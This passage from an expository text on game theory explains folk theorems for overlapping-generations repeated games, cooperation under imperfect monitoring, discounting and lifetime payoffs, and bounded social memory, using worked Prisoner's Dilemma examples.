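The models so far assume that members know exactly who worked. Lancia and Russo (2018), in *Sustaining Cooperation Through Strategic Self-Interested Actions*, study a two-member organization in which members see only the output. Output may be bad because the young member shirked or because of bad luck. The organization still has to punish bad output sometimes, or the young would always shirk.

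The Prisoner's Dilemma can illustrate this loss. We take its payoffs as averages, with no discounting. A young member gets 0 by working and 1 by shirking, and in old age gets 5 if the next young member works and 1 otherwise. We assume output is bad 10 per cent of the time if the young member works and 50 per cent if they shirk. After bad output, the members hold a public lottery to decide whether cooperation ends for good.

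Shirking raises the chance of bad output by 40 percentage points, and the end of cooperation lowers the young member's payoff in old age by 4. If cooperation ends with probability p after bad output, the threat deters shirking when the expected loss, 0.4 × p × 4, is at least 1, the gain from shirking. So p must be at least 0.625. Even if everyone works, there is then a 6.25 per cent chance in each period that cooperation ends. Cooperation lasts 16 periods on average, and a member's expected lifetime payoff is 4.75 instead of 5.

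In Lancia and Russo's general formula, the loss from imperfect observation is

(gain from shirking) / (L − 1),

where L is the probability of bad output after shirking divided by its probability after work. Here L is 5, so the loss is 1/4. The organization can reduce it by observing effort more accurately or by making shirking less attractive.

Lancia and Russo propose that the organization make future cooperation depend on activities that benefit only the member, which it can observe even when it can't observe effort. Some of these activities compete with work, as consulting does for a professor. Others make work easier, as training can. The organization should allow less consulting and require more training than a member who intended to work would choose.

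A limit on consulting hurts shirkers more than workers, because shirkers have more time and energy for consulting. Suppose the limit lowers a young worker's payoff by 0.05 and a shirker's by 0.45. The gain from shirking then falls from 1 to 0.6, so the lottery needs to end cooperation after only 37.5 per cent of bad outputs, and cooperation lasts about 27 periods on average. The lifetime payoff is 4.80, so the young member gains overall despite the limit. Anyone who exceeds the limit is certain to lose the next member's cooperation.

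Lancia and Russo prove that the best rule of this kind raises both expected output and members' lifetime utility whenever outside activities affect the cost of work. Newcomers need to know the organization's past output, but only their immediate predecessor's outside activities. The rule matters less as output becomes a better guide to effort.

In an earlier paper, *Cooperation in Organizations through Self-Commitment Actions* (2016), Lancia and Russo warn against simply imposing a minimum amount of work. A minimum raises output directly, but it also makes outside activities less useful for showing a willingness to cooperate. Rangel's compulsory pensions weakened voluntary investment in a similar way.

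With three generations, Lancia and Russo conclude that younger workers are always more tempted than middle-aged ones. They recommend the strictest rules for the young, with looser consulting limits and lower training requirements as members age. "Always" seems too strong, because in the team of four, the youngest member has the most to lose from a collapse if members can observe effort almost perfectly and discount little. The recommendation is more convincing where members are impatient or work is a net loss to them.

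### How the team starts and why it keeps its norm

Under all these agreements, the punishment for an offence is a permanent end to cooperation, so after an offence members would be tempted to declare a fresh start, as they were under the permanent rule for pensions. Dickson and Shepsle acknowledge that they do not deal with such renegotiation. They also find it more plausible that groups would punish only the offender, as when a tribe banishes a warrior or a party denies a disloyal politician a committee seat.

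Expulsion would suit Ben's case well. He would lose the 6 he expects in his last period, which is enough to deter him, and his colleagues would lose nothing because he was not going to work in that period anyway. Expelling Dan would deprive the team of two periods of effort unless it could find a replacement. Expulsion also works only if the team can keep former members from enjoying what it produces, which may be impossible if it produces the defence of a village.

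Founding the team raises a different problem. Dickson and Shepsle assume that the team exists before any particular member joins. Suppose instead that four newcomers found it together. If all of them stay for four periods, they all leave at once and the agreement fails. They could stagger their retirements by leaving after one, two, three and four periods, with total payoffs of 6, 7, 8 and 9. Each would do better than in a team where nobody works, but they must still decide who leaves first. The first to leave has the smallest total but does no work, so the choice may depend on what the founders could do elsewhere.

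Even an established team could settle on another norm, including the one under which nobody works. A vote helps only if members expect everyone to follow the result. *Endogenous agendas and seniority advantage* argues that the benefits of seniority in legislatures, such as putting experienced people in charge and avoiding contests for authority, do not explain why individual legislators would choose a rule that favours senior colleagues.

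Competition between organizations does not necessarily eliminate the worse norms. Eeckhout notes that members of some organizations cooperate much more willingly than members of others, and finds that these differences can persist even when organizations have someone in authority, because competition limits what that person can do.

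## Folk theorems for players who live long but not for ever

In the team of ten, members shirk only in the last of their ten periods, so the team loses less to retirement as careers get longer. Folk theorems for overlapping-generations games generalize this by showing that a community of long-lived players can reach almost any payoff that permanent players could. Salant (1991) studied such a community in *A repeated game with finitely lived overlapping generations of players*. Kandori and Smith (1992) published theorems for groups of any size in *Folk theorems in overlapping generations games*. Both assume that newcomers know what earlier players did.

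### Cooperation over a life of twenty periods

Suppose two players play the Prisoner's Dilemma in every period, each player lives for 20 periods, and a new player replaces the older one every 10 periods. Each player then spends 10 periods with an older partner and 10 with a younger one. They agree to cooperate in every period except an old player's last, when the old player defects and the young one cooperates. After any other defection, everybody defects from then on.

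| Period of life | Player's action | Partner's action | Payoff per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 9 | Cooperates | Cooperates | 3 |
| 10 | Cooperates | Defects | 0 |
| 11 to 19 | Cooperates | Cooperates | 3 |
| 20 | Defects | Cooperates | 5 |

Without discounting, the average payoff is

(18 × 3 + 0 + 5) / 20 = 2.95.

If overlaps last K periods, players live for 2K periods and earn an average of 3 − 1/(2K) per period. This is 2.5 when K = 1, as in Ben's two-period life, and 2.99 when K = 50. Compared with constant cooperation, a player loses 3 when the old partner defects and gains 2 by defecting when old, for a net loss of 1 however long the player lives.

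A player who breaks the agreement gains immediately but then gets a payoff of only 1 in each remaining period. The case in which players live for three periods is worth checking.

| Period of life | Immediate gain from defecting | Later loss, undiscounted | Lowest δ that deters it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 2 | 21 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 1 | 22 | 0.33 |
| 19 | 2 | 4 | 0.50 |

The old player in period 19 has only one period left, but that period is worth 5 if the agreement holds and 1 if it doesn't. This terminal bonus is just large enough to make the old player's threshold 1/2, the same as for a permanent pair. The threshold is also 1/2 in every period from 11 to 18.

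The young player is most tempted to break the agreement in period 9. The partner is about to defect, so the young player will get 0 in the next period if the agreement holds and 1 if it has collapsed. The benefits of keeping to the agreement start only after that. If δ is at least about 0.67, nobody wants to break the agreement at any age.

The punishment doesn't have to be permanent. The players could defect until the offender retires and then start cooperating again. The offender would still get 1 in every remaining period of life, so the thresholds would stay the same, but later generations would no longer suffer for the offence.

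A life counts as long if players can respond to one another many times. Benoît and Krishna point out that a folk theorem also holds for short-lived players who respond frequently. If people work for two years and one of them retires each year, choosing actions monthly gives overlaps of 12 periods and an average payoff of 2.96. Choosing weekly raises the average payoff to 2.99.

### A small reward at the end

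A fairly small reward at the end of a career can sustain cooperation throughout it. Suppose two people play the Prisoner's Dilemma exactly twenty times, and each earns a total of 60 if both always cooperate. An outsider promises each of them a bonus of slightly more than 2 at the end if both have cooperated throughout. Defecting in round 20 would gain a player 2 but lose the larger bonus, and defecting earlier would also lose the gains from later cooperation.

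Benoît and Krishna suggest that the gold watch some companies give retiring employees may work this way, since it is worth very little compared with a lifetime's wages. Pensions and buyouts that depend on good conduct may have the same effect.

An overlapping community can provide the bonus itself, because some members stay on after each retirement. Benoît and Krishna prove their version of the folk theorem this way, using the series of retirements as the end-game that gives players something to lose.

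A team of three illustrates their proof. As in the earlier team of four, a member who works gives up 5 and provides 2 to everyone, including themselves. If all three work, each gets 6 − 5 = 1. If one shirks, the shirker gets 4 and the other two get −1 each. If nobody works, everyone gets 0. Ann, Ben and Carla work together for many periods and then retire in that order, a short time apart.

While all three are working, each can gain 3 by shirking. The team therefore has to promise each of them at least 3 more from the end-game than they would get if cooperation collapsed. Suppose each member's bonus is to shirk for one period before retirement while the others work. Ann gets 4, which is enough. Ben gets −1 during Ann's bonus and 4 during his own, for a total of 3, which is just enough. Carla has to work through both of their bonuses and gets −1 − 1 + 4 = 2, so she would rather shirk earlier.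 A two-period bonus raises her total to 6, which is enough.

In the general proof, too, later retirees get longer bonuses to make up for the bonuses they have to provide. Long enough bonuses deter shirking in the last periods before the retirements begin. Members then have more to lose by shirking earlier, because they would also lose the cooperation in those last periods. The bonuses can therefore stay the same length however long the members work together.

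### When punishment is costly

The punishments so far require no sacrifice from the punishers, because defecting or shirking is already their best reply. In other games, players may have to choose actions that hurt themselves to hold an offender to the minmax payoff. They will do this only if they expect a reward later.

*A New Folk Theorem in OLG Games* (Morooka, 2022) gives a complete plan for such games. Players follow the target play most of the time, but shortly before each retirement they give the oldest player the highest payoff available for several periods. If someone deviates early enough, the others hold that player to the minmax payoff for a while, and then everyone moves to a settlement that is worse for the offender than for the punishers.

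This plan doesn't work close to a retirement, because the oldest player has no time left to collect a reward for helping to punish a young player who deviates. So after such a deviation, the players play an equilibrium of the stage game, which nobody needs a reward to follow, until the oldest player has left. Then they punish the young offender with a period of lower payoffs. If the oldest player is the offender, the others can withhold the terminal bonus and keep that player at the minmax payoff until retirement.

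Morooka's conditions determine how long each stage has to last. Suppose payoffs in a game range from −1 to 5, everyone's minmax payoff is 0, and the target payoff is 2 for each player. After a punishment, the settlement gives the offender 1 and the others 2. Without discounting, the following lengths are enough.

| Stage | Why it has to be this long | Periods |
|---|---|---|
| Holding an early offender to the minmax payoff | A deviation gains at most 6, and each period of punishment costs the offender at least 1 | 7 |
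| Settlement after the punishment | A punisher could gain at most 13 by refusing, and would then lose 1 in each period of the settlement | 14 |
| Terminal bonus of 5 per period | The oldest player could gain at most 26 by deviating in the 21 periods before the bonus | 6 |
| Postponed punishment of a young player | A young player could gain at most 6 in each of the last 27 periods before a retirement, or 162 in total | 163 |

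The first two stages take 21 periods, so a deviation fewer than 21 periods before the bonus begins leaves too little time for them. The last 27 periods, including the 6 of the bonus, therefore need separate rules. The postponed punishment must fit into the ordinary play of the next overlap, so overlaps must last at least 170 periods. With three positions, players would live for at least 510 periods.

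These figures are much larger than most games need, because the conditions assume the worst possible payoffs at every step. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, overlaps of only one period were enough to support an agreement. Still, in a theorem that covers every game, "long enough" can mean very long.

### Waiting until the offender has gone

In the last example, the settlement rewarded the punishers without rewarding the offender equally, which is not always possible. Folk theorems for permanent players often assume full dimensionality, meaning that the players' payoffs can vary independently. With three players, for instance, the feasible payoffs must fill a three-dimensional region, not just a plane or a line.

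Abreu, Dutta and Smith (1992), in *Folk Theorems for Repeated Games*, cite Fudenberg and Maskin's counterexample to the folk theorem, in which all players always receive the same payoff. In a simple game of this kind, three players each choose left or right. Everyone gets 1 if all three match, and 0 otherwise. Two players can hold the third to 0 by choosing different sides, so everyone's minmax payoff is 0. A standard folk theorem would therefore allow an average payoff of, say, 0.1.

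Three permanent players cannot have an equilibrium with such a low average. However they randomize, at least two of them choose the same side with a probability of at least one half. The third can join them on that side and get an expected payoff of at least 1/4. Let w be the lowest average payoff in any equilibrium. A player who deviates for one period and then follows the equilibrium gets at least 1/4 now and an average of at least w afterwards, so

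w ≥ (1 − δ)/4 + δw, and therefore w ≥ 1/4.

The players can't reward the punishers without also rewarding the offender. Suppose Ben and Carla are punishing Ann, with Ben and Ann choosing left and Carla choosing right. Carla could switch to left and get 1. The group could deter her by promising a few periods of matching choices later, but Ann would gain as much from those periods as Carla. A reward large enough to make Carla punish Ann would therefore cancel the punishment.

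Turnover removes this problem. If Ann is the oldest, the group can wait until she retires to reward the players who punish her. Suppose it promises them two periods of matching choices instead of ordinary play, which is worth 0.1 per period. Carla gains 1 if she deviates from the punishment, but loses 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 if the group then withdraws the promise, so she punishes Ann. Ann's successor will share in the reward, but this doesn't affect Ann's punishment.

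This is why Kandori's theorem doesn't need full dimensionality. Two players with identical interests in every period still have different lifetimes, so the community can treat them differently by choosing when to provide good and bad payoffs. Unlike the standard folk theorem for finitely repeated games, the theorem also doesn't require the stage game to have several equilibria, because staggered retirement lets the players create their own rewards. It requires only that some feasible outcome gives everyone more than their minmax payoff.

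### Longer lives require more patience

Waiting for a retirement works only if the players still care about what happens after it. With δ = 0.99, a payoff 10 periods away keeps about 90 per cent of its value, so Carla can be patient about a reward that comes soon. But if Ann has 1,000 periods left, a payoff just after her retirement keeps only about 0.004 per cent of its value. Even if the group promised matching choices in every period after that, for ever, this would be worth only about 0.004 to Carla today, so she would deviate to get 1.

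Longer lives can therefore undermine this kind of cooperation if players' patience stays the same. If δ rises to 0.9999, a delay of 1,000 periods reduces the reward's value by only about a tenth, and the promise of the reward sustains cooperation again.

Smith distinguishes between uniform and non-uniform folk theorems. A uniform theorem holds for every combination of overlap length and discount factor above fixed minimums, so players' lives can lengthen without any increase in patience. In a non-uniform theorem, the discount factor has to approach 1 as lives lengthen. As Abreu and colleagues explain, Kandori's theorem is non-uniform, and Smith proved theorems of both kinds.

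A uniform theorem can't rely on waiting for retirements, so the stage game must allow the players to treat one another differently. Smith originally assumed full dimensionality. Abreu and colleagues state that a weaker condition is enough, that no two players have equivalent payoffs. Two players' payoffs are equivalent if changing the scale and zero point of one gives the other, so both players always rank outcomes and gambles the same way. Under this condition, the community can reach a target payoff exactly, not just approximately. Abreu and colleagues suspect that a uniform theorem needs the condition, but leave the question open.

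Other versions take the limits one at a time. Benoît and Krishna keep the time between successive retirements fixed. They let lives become as long as necessary for each discount factor, and only then let the discount factor approach 1. For any number of generations, their theorem gives an equilibrium in which all of those generations get approximately the target payoff. Morooka likewise fixes a discount factor close to 1 and then chooses lives long enough for it. When the limits are taken in this order, players can even earn average lifetime payoffs outside the range that the stage game allows.

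| Theorem | Patience and length of life | What the stage game must allow |
|---|---|---|
| Kandori; Smith, non-uniform | Patience rises as lives lengthen | Players may all have the same payoffs |
| Smith, uniform | Any sufficiently long overlap works with any δ close enough to 1 | The community can reward players separately |
| Benoît and Krishna | Lives lengthen for each δ, and then δ approaches 1 | Players may have equivalent payoffs, but this can raise the minimum |
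| Morooka | Lives are long enough for a given δ close to 1 | As for Benoît and Krishna |

The minimum is higher in the last two rows because players with equivalent payoffs won't help to punish one another, as in the matching game. To account for this, Benoît and Krishna replace each player's minmax payoff with an "effective" one, which raises the minimum in the matching game from 0 to 1/4.

In real organizations, longer careers help in the uniform case, because they leave more time for rewards and punishments that begin soon after an offence. But if colleagues' interests are so similar that nobody can reward one without rewarding another, a longer career postpones the only moment when the organization can treat them differently.

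### Punishers who have to randomize

Players may have to randomize to hold an offender to the lowest payoff they can force on them. Suppose a punisher and an offender each choose heads or tails. The offender wins 1 if the choices match and loses 1 if they don't. The offender can always win if the punisher's choice is predictable, but averages 0 if the punisher tosses a fair coin each time.

Other players can see whether the punisher chose heads or tails, but not whether a coin toss determined the choice. Even if the punisher has a private reason to prefer heads, choosing heads once doesn't prove that they departed from the plan, so the community can't rely on the simple threat to punish anyone who does.

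In infinitely repeated games, the usual way to make punishers willing to randomize is to adjust their later payoffs so that each possible action is equally attractive to them. Morooka explains that this doesn't work when players have finite lives, because the adjustments continue through the rest of the game. Gossner (1996), in *Overlapping Generation Games with Mixed Strategies*, nevertheless proved a folk theorem for overlapping generations when players see only one another's actions. In the proof, punishers are tested statistically, and those who pass are rewarded at the end of their lives.

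Gossner had worked out the method a year earlier for finitely repeated games, in *The Folk Theorem for Finitely Repeated Games with Mixed Strategies* (1995). Suppose a punisher is meant to choose heads or tails by tossing a fair coin in each of 100 periods, and passes a test if the number of heads is between 40 and 60. An honest punisher passes about 96 per cent of the time, and one who always chooses heads fails. But a punisher could deliberately choose heads 60 times and still pass, which would let the offender win an average of 0.2 per period by always choosing heads. Over 10,000 periods, the test can be tightened to between 49 and 51 per cent heads, and an honest punisher still passes about 95 per cent of the time. The offender can then win at most about 0.02 per period from such a bias.

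Gossner's test also takes into account what the other players did, because a punisher who simply alternated between heads and tails would choose heads the right number of times but be entirely predictable. The punisher should have chosen heads in about half the periods in which the offender chose heads, and in about half of those in which the offender chose tails. If the offender exploits the alternation, their choices match too often and the punisher fails the test. Otherwise, the punishment is as effective as tossing a fair coin.

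Gossner proves the two results this method needs. If the punishment lasts long enough, players who randomize as instructed will almost certainly pass, whatever the others do. And if all the punishers pass, the offender's average payoff is close to the minmax payoff or below it. The community only needs to make the reward for passing large enough that the punishers won't take a substantial risk of failing. It doesn't have to know how they made their choices or make them randomize perfectly.

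The method has a separate rule for deviations near the end, when there is no time for a long punishment and a reliable test. If anyone deviates then, all players lose their final reward. This punishes innocent players too, but it doesn't require anyone to randomize.

The method depends on the order of limits because the reward comes at the end of a player's life. If the discount factor is fixed and lives become very long, a young punisher will care very little about the reward. Morooka therefore cannot use Gossner's test, and the main theorem in *A New Folk Theorem in OLG Games* covers only punishments that don't require randomization. A second result allows randomization but assumes that players can observe the probabilities with which others randomize.

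### Many possible outcomes

A folk theorem shows only that a community can cooperate. In the twenty-period example, constant defection is still an equilibrium, and it gives everyone an average of 1 instead of 2.95. This equilibrium remains when players live longer, and the equilibria that longer lives add include many in which players cooperate only occasionally and get little more than 1.

Some of these equilibria are also unequal. Suppose the player in one position defects every other period, while the player in the other always cooperates. The first player's payoff alternates between 5 and 3, for an average of 4, and the second's alternates between 0 and 3, for an average of 1.5. Both averages are above the minmax payoff of 1, so players who live long enough and are patient enough can sustain something close to this arrangement. Everyone who enters the worse position will accept it because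 they would be punished for deviating and end up with even less.

As Offerman and colleagues observe, authors usually show that a cooperative outcome is an equilibrium without asking whether people are likely to reach it. Hammond, however, argued that players will recognize that cooperation is in their interest and coordinate on it. This explains why players would choose 2.95 each over 1 each, but not how they would choose between 2.95 each and an arrangement that gives one position 4 and the other 1.5, because the players in the better position would rather keep their 4.

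## What players can earn when they discount the future

The folk theorems of Kandori and Smith cover payoffs that the stage game can produce. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players with equal payoffs can therefore get at most 3 each per period. But if players care less about old age than about youth, every player's discounted lifetime average can exceed 3, even though the two payoffs never total more than 6 in any period.

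### Paying the young first

Suppose there are two positions and overlaps last T periods, so each player spends one overlap young and one old. A payoff in old age comes T periods later than the corresponding payoff in youth, so at the start of life a player gives it δ^T times as much weight. If Δ stands for δ^T, a player's lifetime average is

(average when young + Δ × average when old) / (1 + Δ).

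Ann and Ben have the same discount factor, but when Ann is old and Ben is young, their overlap has a weight of Δ in Ann's life and 1 in Ben's. This makes a trade possible in which the old cooperate and the young defect, instead of both cooperating. Each player then gains 2 when young (5 instead of 3) and loses 3 when old (0 instead of 3). Judged from the start of life, the trade is an improvement if 2 is more than 3Δ, which means Δ is below 2/3. It gives each player a lifetime average of 5/(1 + Δ).

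| Δ | Both always cooperate | Young defect, old cooperate | Young cooperate, old defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3 | 2.63 | 2.37 |
| 2/3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3.33 | 1.67 |
| 0.1 | 3 | 4.55 | 0.45 |

The last column shows the bargain between Ben and Carla, which rewards players in old age and so loses value as Δ falls. Paying the young first has the opposite effect on the founding generation from a pension, because the players who are old at the start get 0 and were never young under the arrangement.

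Kochov and Song point out that two permanent players with standard preferences and the same discount factor gain nothing by trading across time, because a given period has the same weight for both. The two can trade if one is more patient. As Kim and Morooka explain, Lehrer and Pauzner showed in 1999 that the patient player can give up payoffs early in return for higher ones later. In *Coordination with Differential Time Preferences*, Agranov, Kim and Yariv (2023) paired laboratory subjects with different discount factors in repeated coordination games and found that the more impatient ones got the higher payoffs first. Even small differences in discounting significantly reduced coordination failures. In an overlapping-generations game, age creates the difference, and the corresponding rule is to give players the higher payoffs while they are young.

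### One plan per overlap is enough

Kim and Morooka work out every combination of lifetime averages that a community could produce, whether or not its members would be willing to carry out the plan. They assume that each generation repeats what the previous one did, but the number of possible plans still grows enormously with the length of life. Their main result is that they can find every combination by considering only the few plans in which players keep to the same actions throughout an overlap, together with lotteries between those plans.

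Suppose, for example, that an overlap lasts two periods and δ is 0.5. Both players cooperate in the first period, and Ben alone defects in the second. The second period counts half as much as the first, so their weights are 2/3 and 1/3. The players could instead hold a public lottery at the start of the overlap. With probability 2/3 they both cooperate in both periods, and with probability 1/3 Ben alone defects in both. Either way, Ben's expected average for the overlap is 3.67 and his partner's is 2.

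The lottery gives both players the right average because neither retires during the overlap, so both give the second period half the weight of the first. A single lottery could not replace a plan that runs across a retirement, because the newcomer gives full weight to a period that the other player has already discounted. Each overlap therefore has its own lottery, and newcomers don't need to know how earlier ones turned out.

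The Prisoner's Dilemma has four possible pairs of actions, so there are only 4 × 4 = 16 plans to consider, however long players live. The discount factor and the length of an overlap matter only through Δ. Players with δ = 0.5 and overlaps of one period can reach the same averages as players with δ = 0.99 and overlaps of 69 periods, because Δ is about 0.5 in both cases.

With n players, the overlaps in a player's life have weights of 1, Δ, Δ² and so on. A community can therefore give players different average payoffs even if their interests coincide in every period. Suppose the three players in the matching game choose the same side, which earns them 1 each, only in overlaps when the player in position one is the youngest. If Δ is 0.5, players in that position average 0.57, while those in the other two average 0.29 and 0.14. Kim and Morooka show that the three players' averages can vary independently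 whenever Δ is below 1, whereas with permanent players they would always be equal.

### Patience narrows the possibilities

Kim and Morooka's other main result is that the set of feasible lifetime averages shrinks as Δ rises. When Δ is 1, players weigh all ages equally, and the community can produce only what the stage game allows. As Δ approaches 0, only youth counts, and every player can average nearly 5. The set therefore grows with longer overlaps and shrinks with a higher discount factor.

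For two players, the proof starts with the plan that gives a patient community the highest total of lifetime averages. Under this plan, players must get at least as much when young as when old. Otherwise the community could raise the total by swapping what it does when position one is young with what it does when position two is young. A less patient community following the same plan gives more weight to youth, so its total is at least as high. The same reasoning applies if the community values one position more than the other. With more than two players, the proof compares equally long stretches at the beginning and end of life.

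The set stays the same only if the stage game lets the community choose each player's payoff independently, since there is then nothing to trade. Lower patience can also make some plans impossible if generations get different payoffs. In Kim and Morooka's counterexample, players live for two periods, and in each period one position gets 1 and the other gets 0. Position one gets the 1 in periods 1 and 2, and position two gets it from period 3 on. The player who enters position two in period 2 gets 0 and then 1, for an average of δ/(1 + δ). A less patient player in that place would average less, and the community could raise that average only by lowering the payoff of the first player in position one.

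### What the old will accept

Some feasible average payoffs cannot be reached in equilibrium because old players would not cooperate. If players receive their high payoffs when young, as with a loan, they have to cooperate with defectors when old. An old player who does this for the rest of life gets 0 per period, which is below the minmax payoff of 1, so no threat can stop the player from defecting. The average of 3.33 at Δ = 0.5 is therefore not an equilibrium payoff. Under the opposite order, as in a pension, the prospect of a later reward gives young players a reason to cooperate.

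The old will keep to a less demanding agreement, in which the young alternate between defecting and cooperating while the old cooperate. The young then average 4, and the old average 1.5, which is more than their minmax payoff. In the last period of the overlap, the old defect and the young cooperate instead. If anyone departs from this agreement, everybody defects from then on.

As in the twenty-period example, the old player receives a bonus in the last period, which keeps them cooperating until then. The young player provides the bonus to keep the agreement going, since an average of 1.5 in old age is better than 1.

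If δ is 0.99, nobody gains by breaking this agreement at any of the following overlap lengths.

| Periods in an overlap | Δ | Lifetime average |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | 0.81 | 2.85 |
| 101 | 0.36 | 3.33 |
| 301 | 0.05 | 3.89 |
| 501 | 0.01 | 3.99 |

With short overlaps, players would do better to cooperate in almost every period, but with long ones the agreement gives them well over 3. Each player provides the bonus at the end of youth. As overlaps lengthen, that moment falls further from the start of life, so providing the bonus reduces their discounted payoff less.

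### Morooka's cube

The young can get more than 4 by defecting more often. Suppose they defect in two periods out of three while the old always cooperate. The young then average (5 + 5 + 3)/3 = 13/3, or about 4.33, and the old average exactly 1. If the young defect slightly less often, the old have a reason to keep cooperating, and lifetime averages can still come close to 13/3 when overlaps are long.

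Morooka (2021) proved a folk theorem for such arrangements in *Equilibrium payoffs in two-player discounted OLG games*. It concerns the smallest rectangle containing all feasible stage-game payoff pairs that give both players more than their minmax payoffs. Sufficiently patient players can reach any point inside this rectangle, provided that their lives are long enough for their discount factor. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the rectangle runs from 1 to 13/3 for each player. Permanent players could give one of them 13/3 only by holding the other to 1, but with overlapping generations both can get nearly 13/3.

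This theorem assumes that players can hold public lotteries and observe the probabilities with which others randomize. A year later, Morooka removed both assumptions and extended the result to any number of players, with a cube in place of the rectangle. Instead of using lotteries, players rotate through a fixed sequence of actions, as the young did when they alternated, so they reach their targets only approximately.

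In Morooka's equilibrium, the long stretch of play before each terminal bonus gives the youngest player their target payoff, while the others accept less, though still more than their minmax payoffs. Every player receives their target payoff first, so when lives are long, their lifetime average is close to the target, whatever they get in later overlaps. The community can therefore choose each player's average separately.

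### Why nobody can average more

Morooka also proved that players cannot average more than the cube allows in any periodic equilibrium, where play repeats after each full round of replacements. This holds for every discount factor and lifespan, and even for Nash equilibria that rely on threats players would not carry out. The two-player case is enough to illustrate the argument.

Ben plays with Ann when he is young and with her successor, Carla, when he is old. Let y be Ann's average in old age and z Carla's average in youth. Because play repeats, Carla will also average y in old age. Ann would defect if y were less than 1, and Carla would defect throughout her life if her lifetime average, (z + Δy)/(1 + Δ), were less than 1. With the weights that Ben gives to the two overlaps, his partners' payoffs average

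(y + Δz)/(1 + Δ) = (1 − Δ) × y + Δ × (z + Δy)/(1 + Δ).

The right-hand side is a weighted average of Ann's payoff in old age and Carla's lifetime average. Both are at least 1, so the average payoff of Ben's partners, calculated with Ben's weights, is also at least 1. In every outcome of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player's payoff plus two thirds of the partner's is at most 5. Ben's average therefore cannot exceed 5 − 2/3 = 13/3.

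### Which kind of patience

The folk theorems of Kandori and Smith and those of Morooka all describe patient players with long lives, but their highest payoffs differ because they take the limits in different orders. If the length of life is fixed and δ then approaches 1, Δ also approaches 1 and players have nothing to trade. If δ is fixed and lives then lengthen, Δ approaches 0. With overlaps of 500 periods, Δ is about 0.007 when δ is 0.99 but 0.95 when δ is 0.9999. At the higher δ, the agreement in which the young alternate would give players about 2.8, so they would do better to cooperate throughout.

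Real careers fall between these extremes. With a discount factor of 0.97 per year and overlaps of twenty years, Δ is about 0.54. If the young average 4 and the old 1.5, a lifetime averages about 3.1, only slightly more than constant cooperation provides. Averages only get near 13/3 if players hardly care about old age at the start of life. These averages value a lifetime only as players do when they enter the game. Once old, they can expect little more than their minmax payoff.

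Players still need some patience, because threats work only on people who care about the future. Kim and Morooka illustrate this with a game in which players live for two periods. The players can coordinate so that the young get 2 and the old get 1. A young player could get 3 by deviating, but both players would then get −1 in the next period. With a discount factor of δ, the young keep to the arrangement if 2 + δ is at least 3 − δ, so δ must be at least 1/2. The lifetime average falls from 1.67 when δ is 1/2 towards 1.5 as δ approaches 1, so the best discount factor is 1/2, the lowest at which the threat works.

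Discounting can also trap players in a poor outcome when they move at different times. Suppose two players get 2 each if both use a good standard, 1 each if both use a bad one, and 0 if their standards differ. Newcomers choose a standard when they enter and keep it for both periods of their lives. If a newcomer's old partner uses the bad standard and the next newcomer will match this one's choice, choosing the bad standard gives 1 + δ. Choosing the good standard gives 0 now and 2δ later, which is less for any δ below 1. If everyone matches their old partner, the bad standard therefore lasts forever.

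Morooka (2020), in *Inefficiency in alternately repeated coordination games with dynastic preferences*, finds that inefficiency can persist in coordination games where players take turns to move, even when their payoffs also depend on what happens after they retire. Earlier studies of coordination games with alternating moves had found only efficient equilibria, and concern for later players should make switching to the good standard more attractive, since they would benefit from it too.

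## When newcomers cannot see the past

Hammond's rule for pensions can require people to trace a run of refusals back through many generations. In *Sustaining Inter-Generational Altruism When Social Memory Is Bounded*, Bhaskar (1994) examined whether a simpler rule could work in a version of Samuelson's model where each young person sees the gifts of only a fixed number of previous generations. He returned to the question in *Informational Constraints and the Overlapping Generations Model* (1998). In both papers, he concludes that the young give nothing unless people randomize.

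### Forgetting one generation at a time

In the pension example, people have 3 units of goods when young and 1 when old, and each young person gives either 1 unit or nothing. Suppose every young person sees the previous two choices, and the rule is to give only if both were gifts. Dan comes after Ben and Carla, so he sees their choices. When he is old, he will depend on Eve, who will see Carla's choice and his. If Eve follows the rule, Dan's lifetime payoffs are as follows.

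| Ben's choice | Carla's choice | What the rule tells Dan to do | Value if Dan gives | Value if Dan refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave | Gave | Give | 1.39 | 1.10 |
| Refused | Gave | Refuse | 1.39 | 1.10 |
| Gave | Refused | Refuse | 0.69 | 1.10 |
| Refused | Refused | Refuse | 0.69 | 1.10 |

If Ben refused and Carla gave, Dan does better by breaking the rule. He is supposed to keep punishing Ben's refusal, but Eve won't know about it. If Dan gives, she will see two gifts, Carla's and his, and will support him. Ben's choice makes no difference to Dan's payoffs in any row, so Dan ignores it.

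Every young person is in the same position, so they all ignore the older of the two choices, and the rule becomes to give if the previous person gave. But if Eve will look only at Dan's choice, Dan gets 1.39 by giving and 1.10 by refusing, even when Carla refused, so he supports Carla anyway. Everyone else reasons the same way, and young people now give no matter what they have seen. Dan can therefore refuse, still receive support from Eve, and have a life worth 1.79. Everyone else can do the same, so nobody gives.

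A shortened version of Hammond's rule does no better. Dan would have to refuse Carla if she had refused a giver, and support her if she had refused a refuser. In both cases Eve will see only Carla's refusal and Dan's choice, so Dan has no reason to treat a justified refusal differently from an unjustified one.

The argument works for any rule under which Dan can predict Eve's response, because no two of the four lives he could have are worth the same, so he always has a strict preference. A longer memory only adds steps. If people see fifty generations back, the first step shows that they ignore the fiftieth choice, the next that they ignore the forty-ninth, and so on. The argument does not apply to Hammond's rule because people with unlimited memory have no oldest choice from which to start.

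This reasoning resembles backward induction, but it starts from the date when people forget an event instead of from the end of the game. It has the same weakness, since a memory of fifty generations requires people to trust a very long chain of reasoning about one another. With a memory of two generations, the chain has only three steps.

### Keeping people indifferent

Randomizing can restore the transfers, even if young people see only the previous choice. Suppose they always give after a gift, and give with a probability of 0.415 after a refusal. If Dan gives, Eve is certain to support him and his life is worth 1.39. If he refuses, it is worth

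ln 3 + 0.415 × ln 2 = 1.39.

Dan is indifferent whatever Carla did, so he is willing to follow the rule. Everyone gives unless someone makes a mistake, and after a mistake somebody gives again after an average of 2.4 generations.

Other probabilities also work. Giving lowers a young person's utility by ln 3 − ln 2 = 0.41, and support in old age raises it by ln 2 = 0.69. Young people are therefore indifferent between giving and refusing whenever a gift raises their chance of support by 0.41/0.69, or about 58.5 percentage points. If they give with probability 0.585 after a gift and never after a refusal, transfers soon end for good. Bhaskar describes his result for randomizing players as a version of the folk theorem, because people can sustain transfers with very little information.

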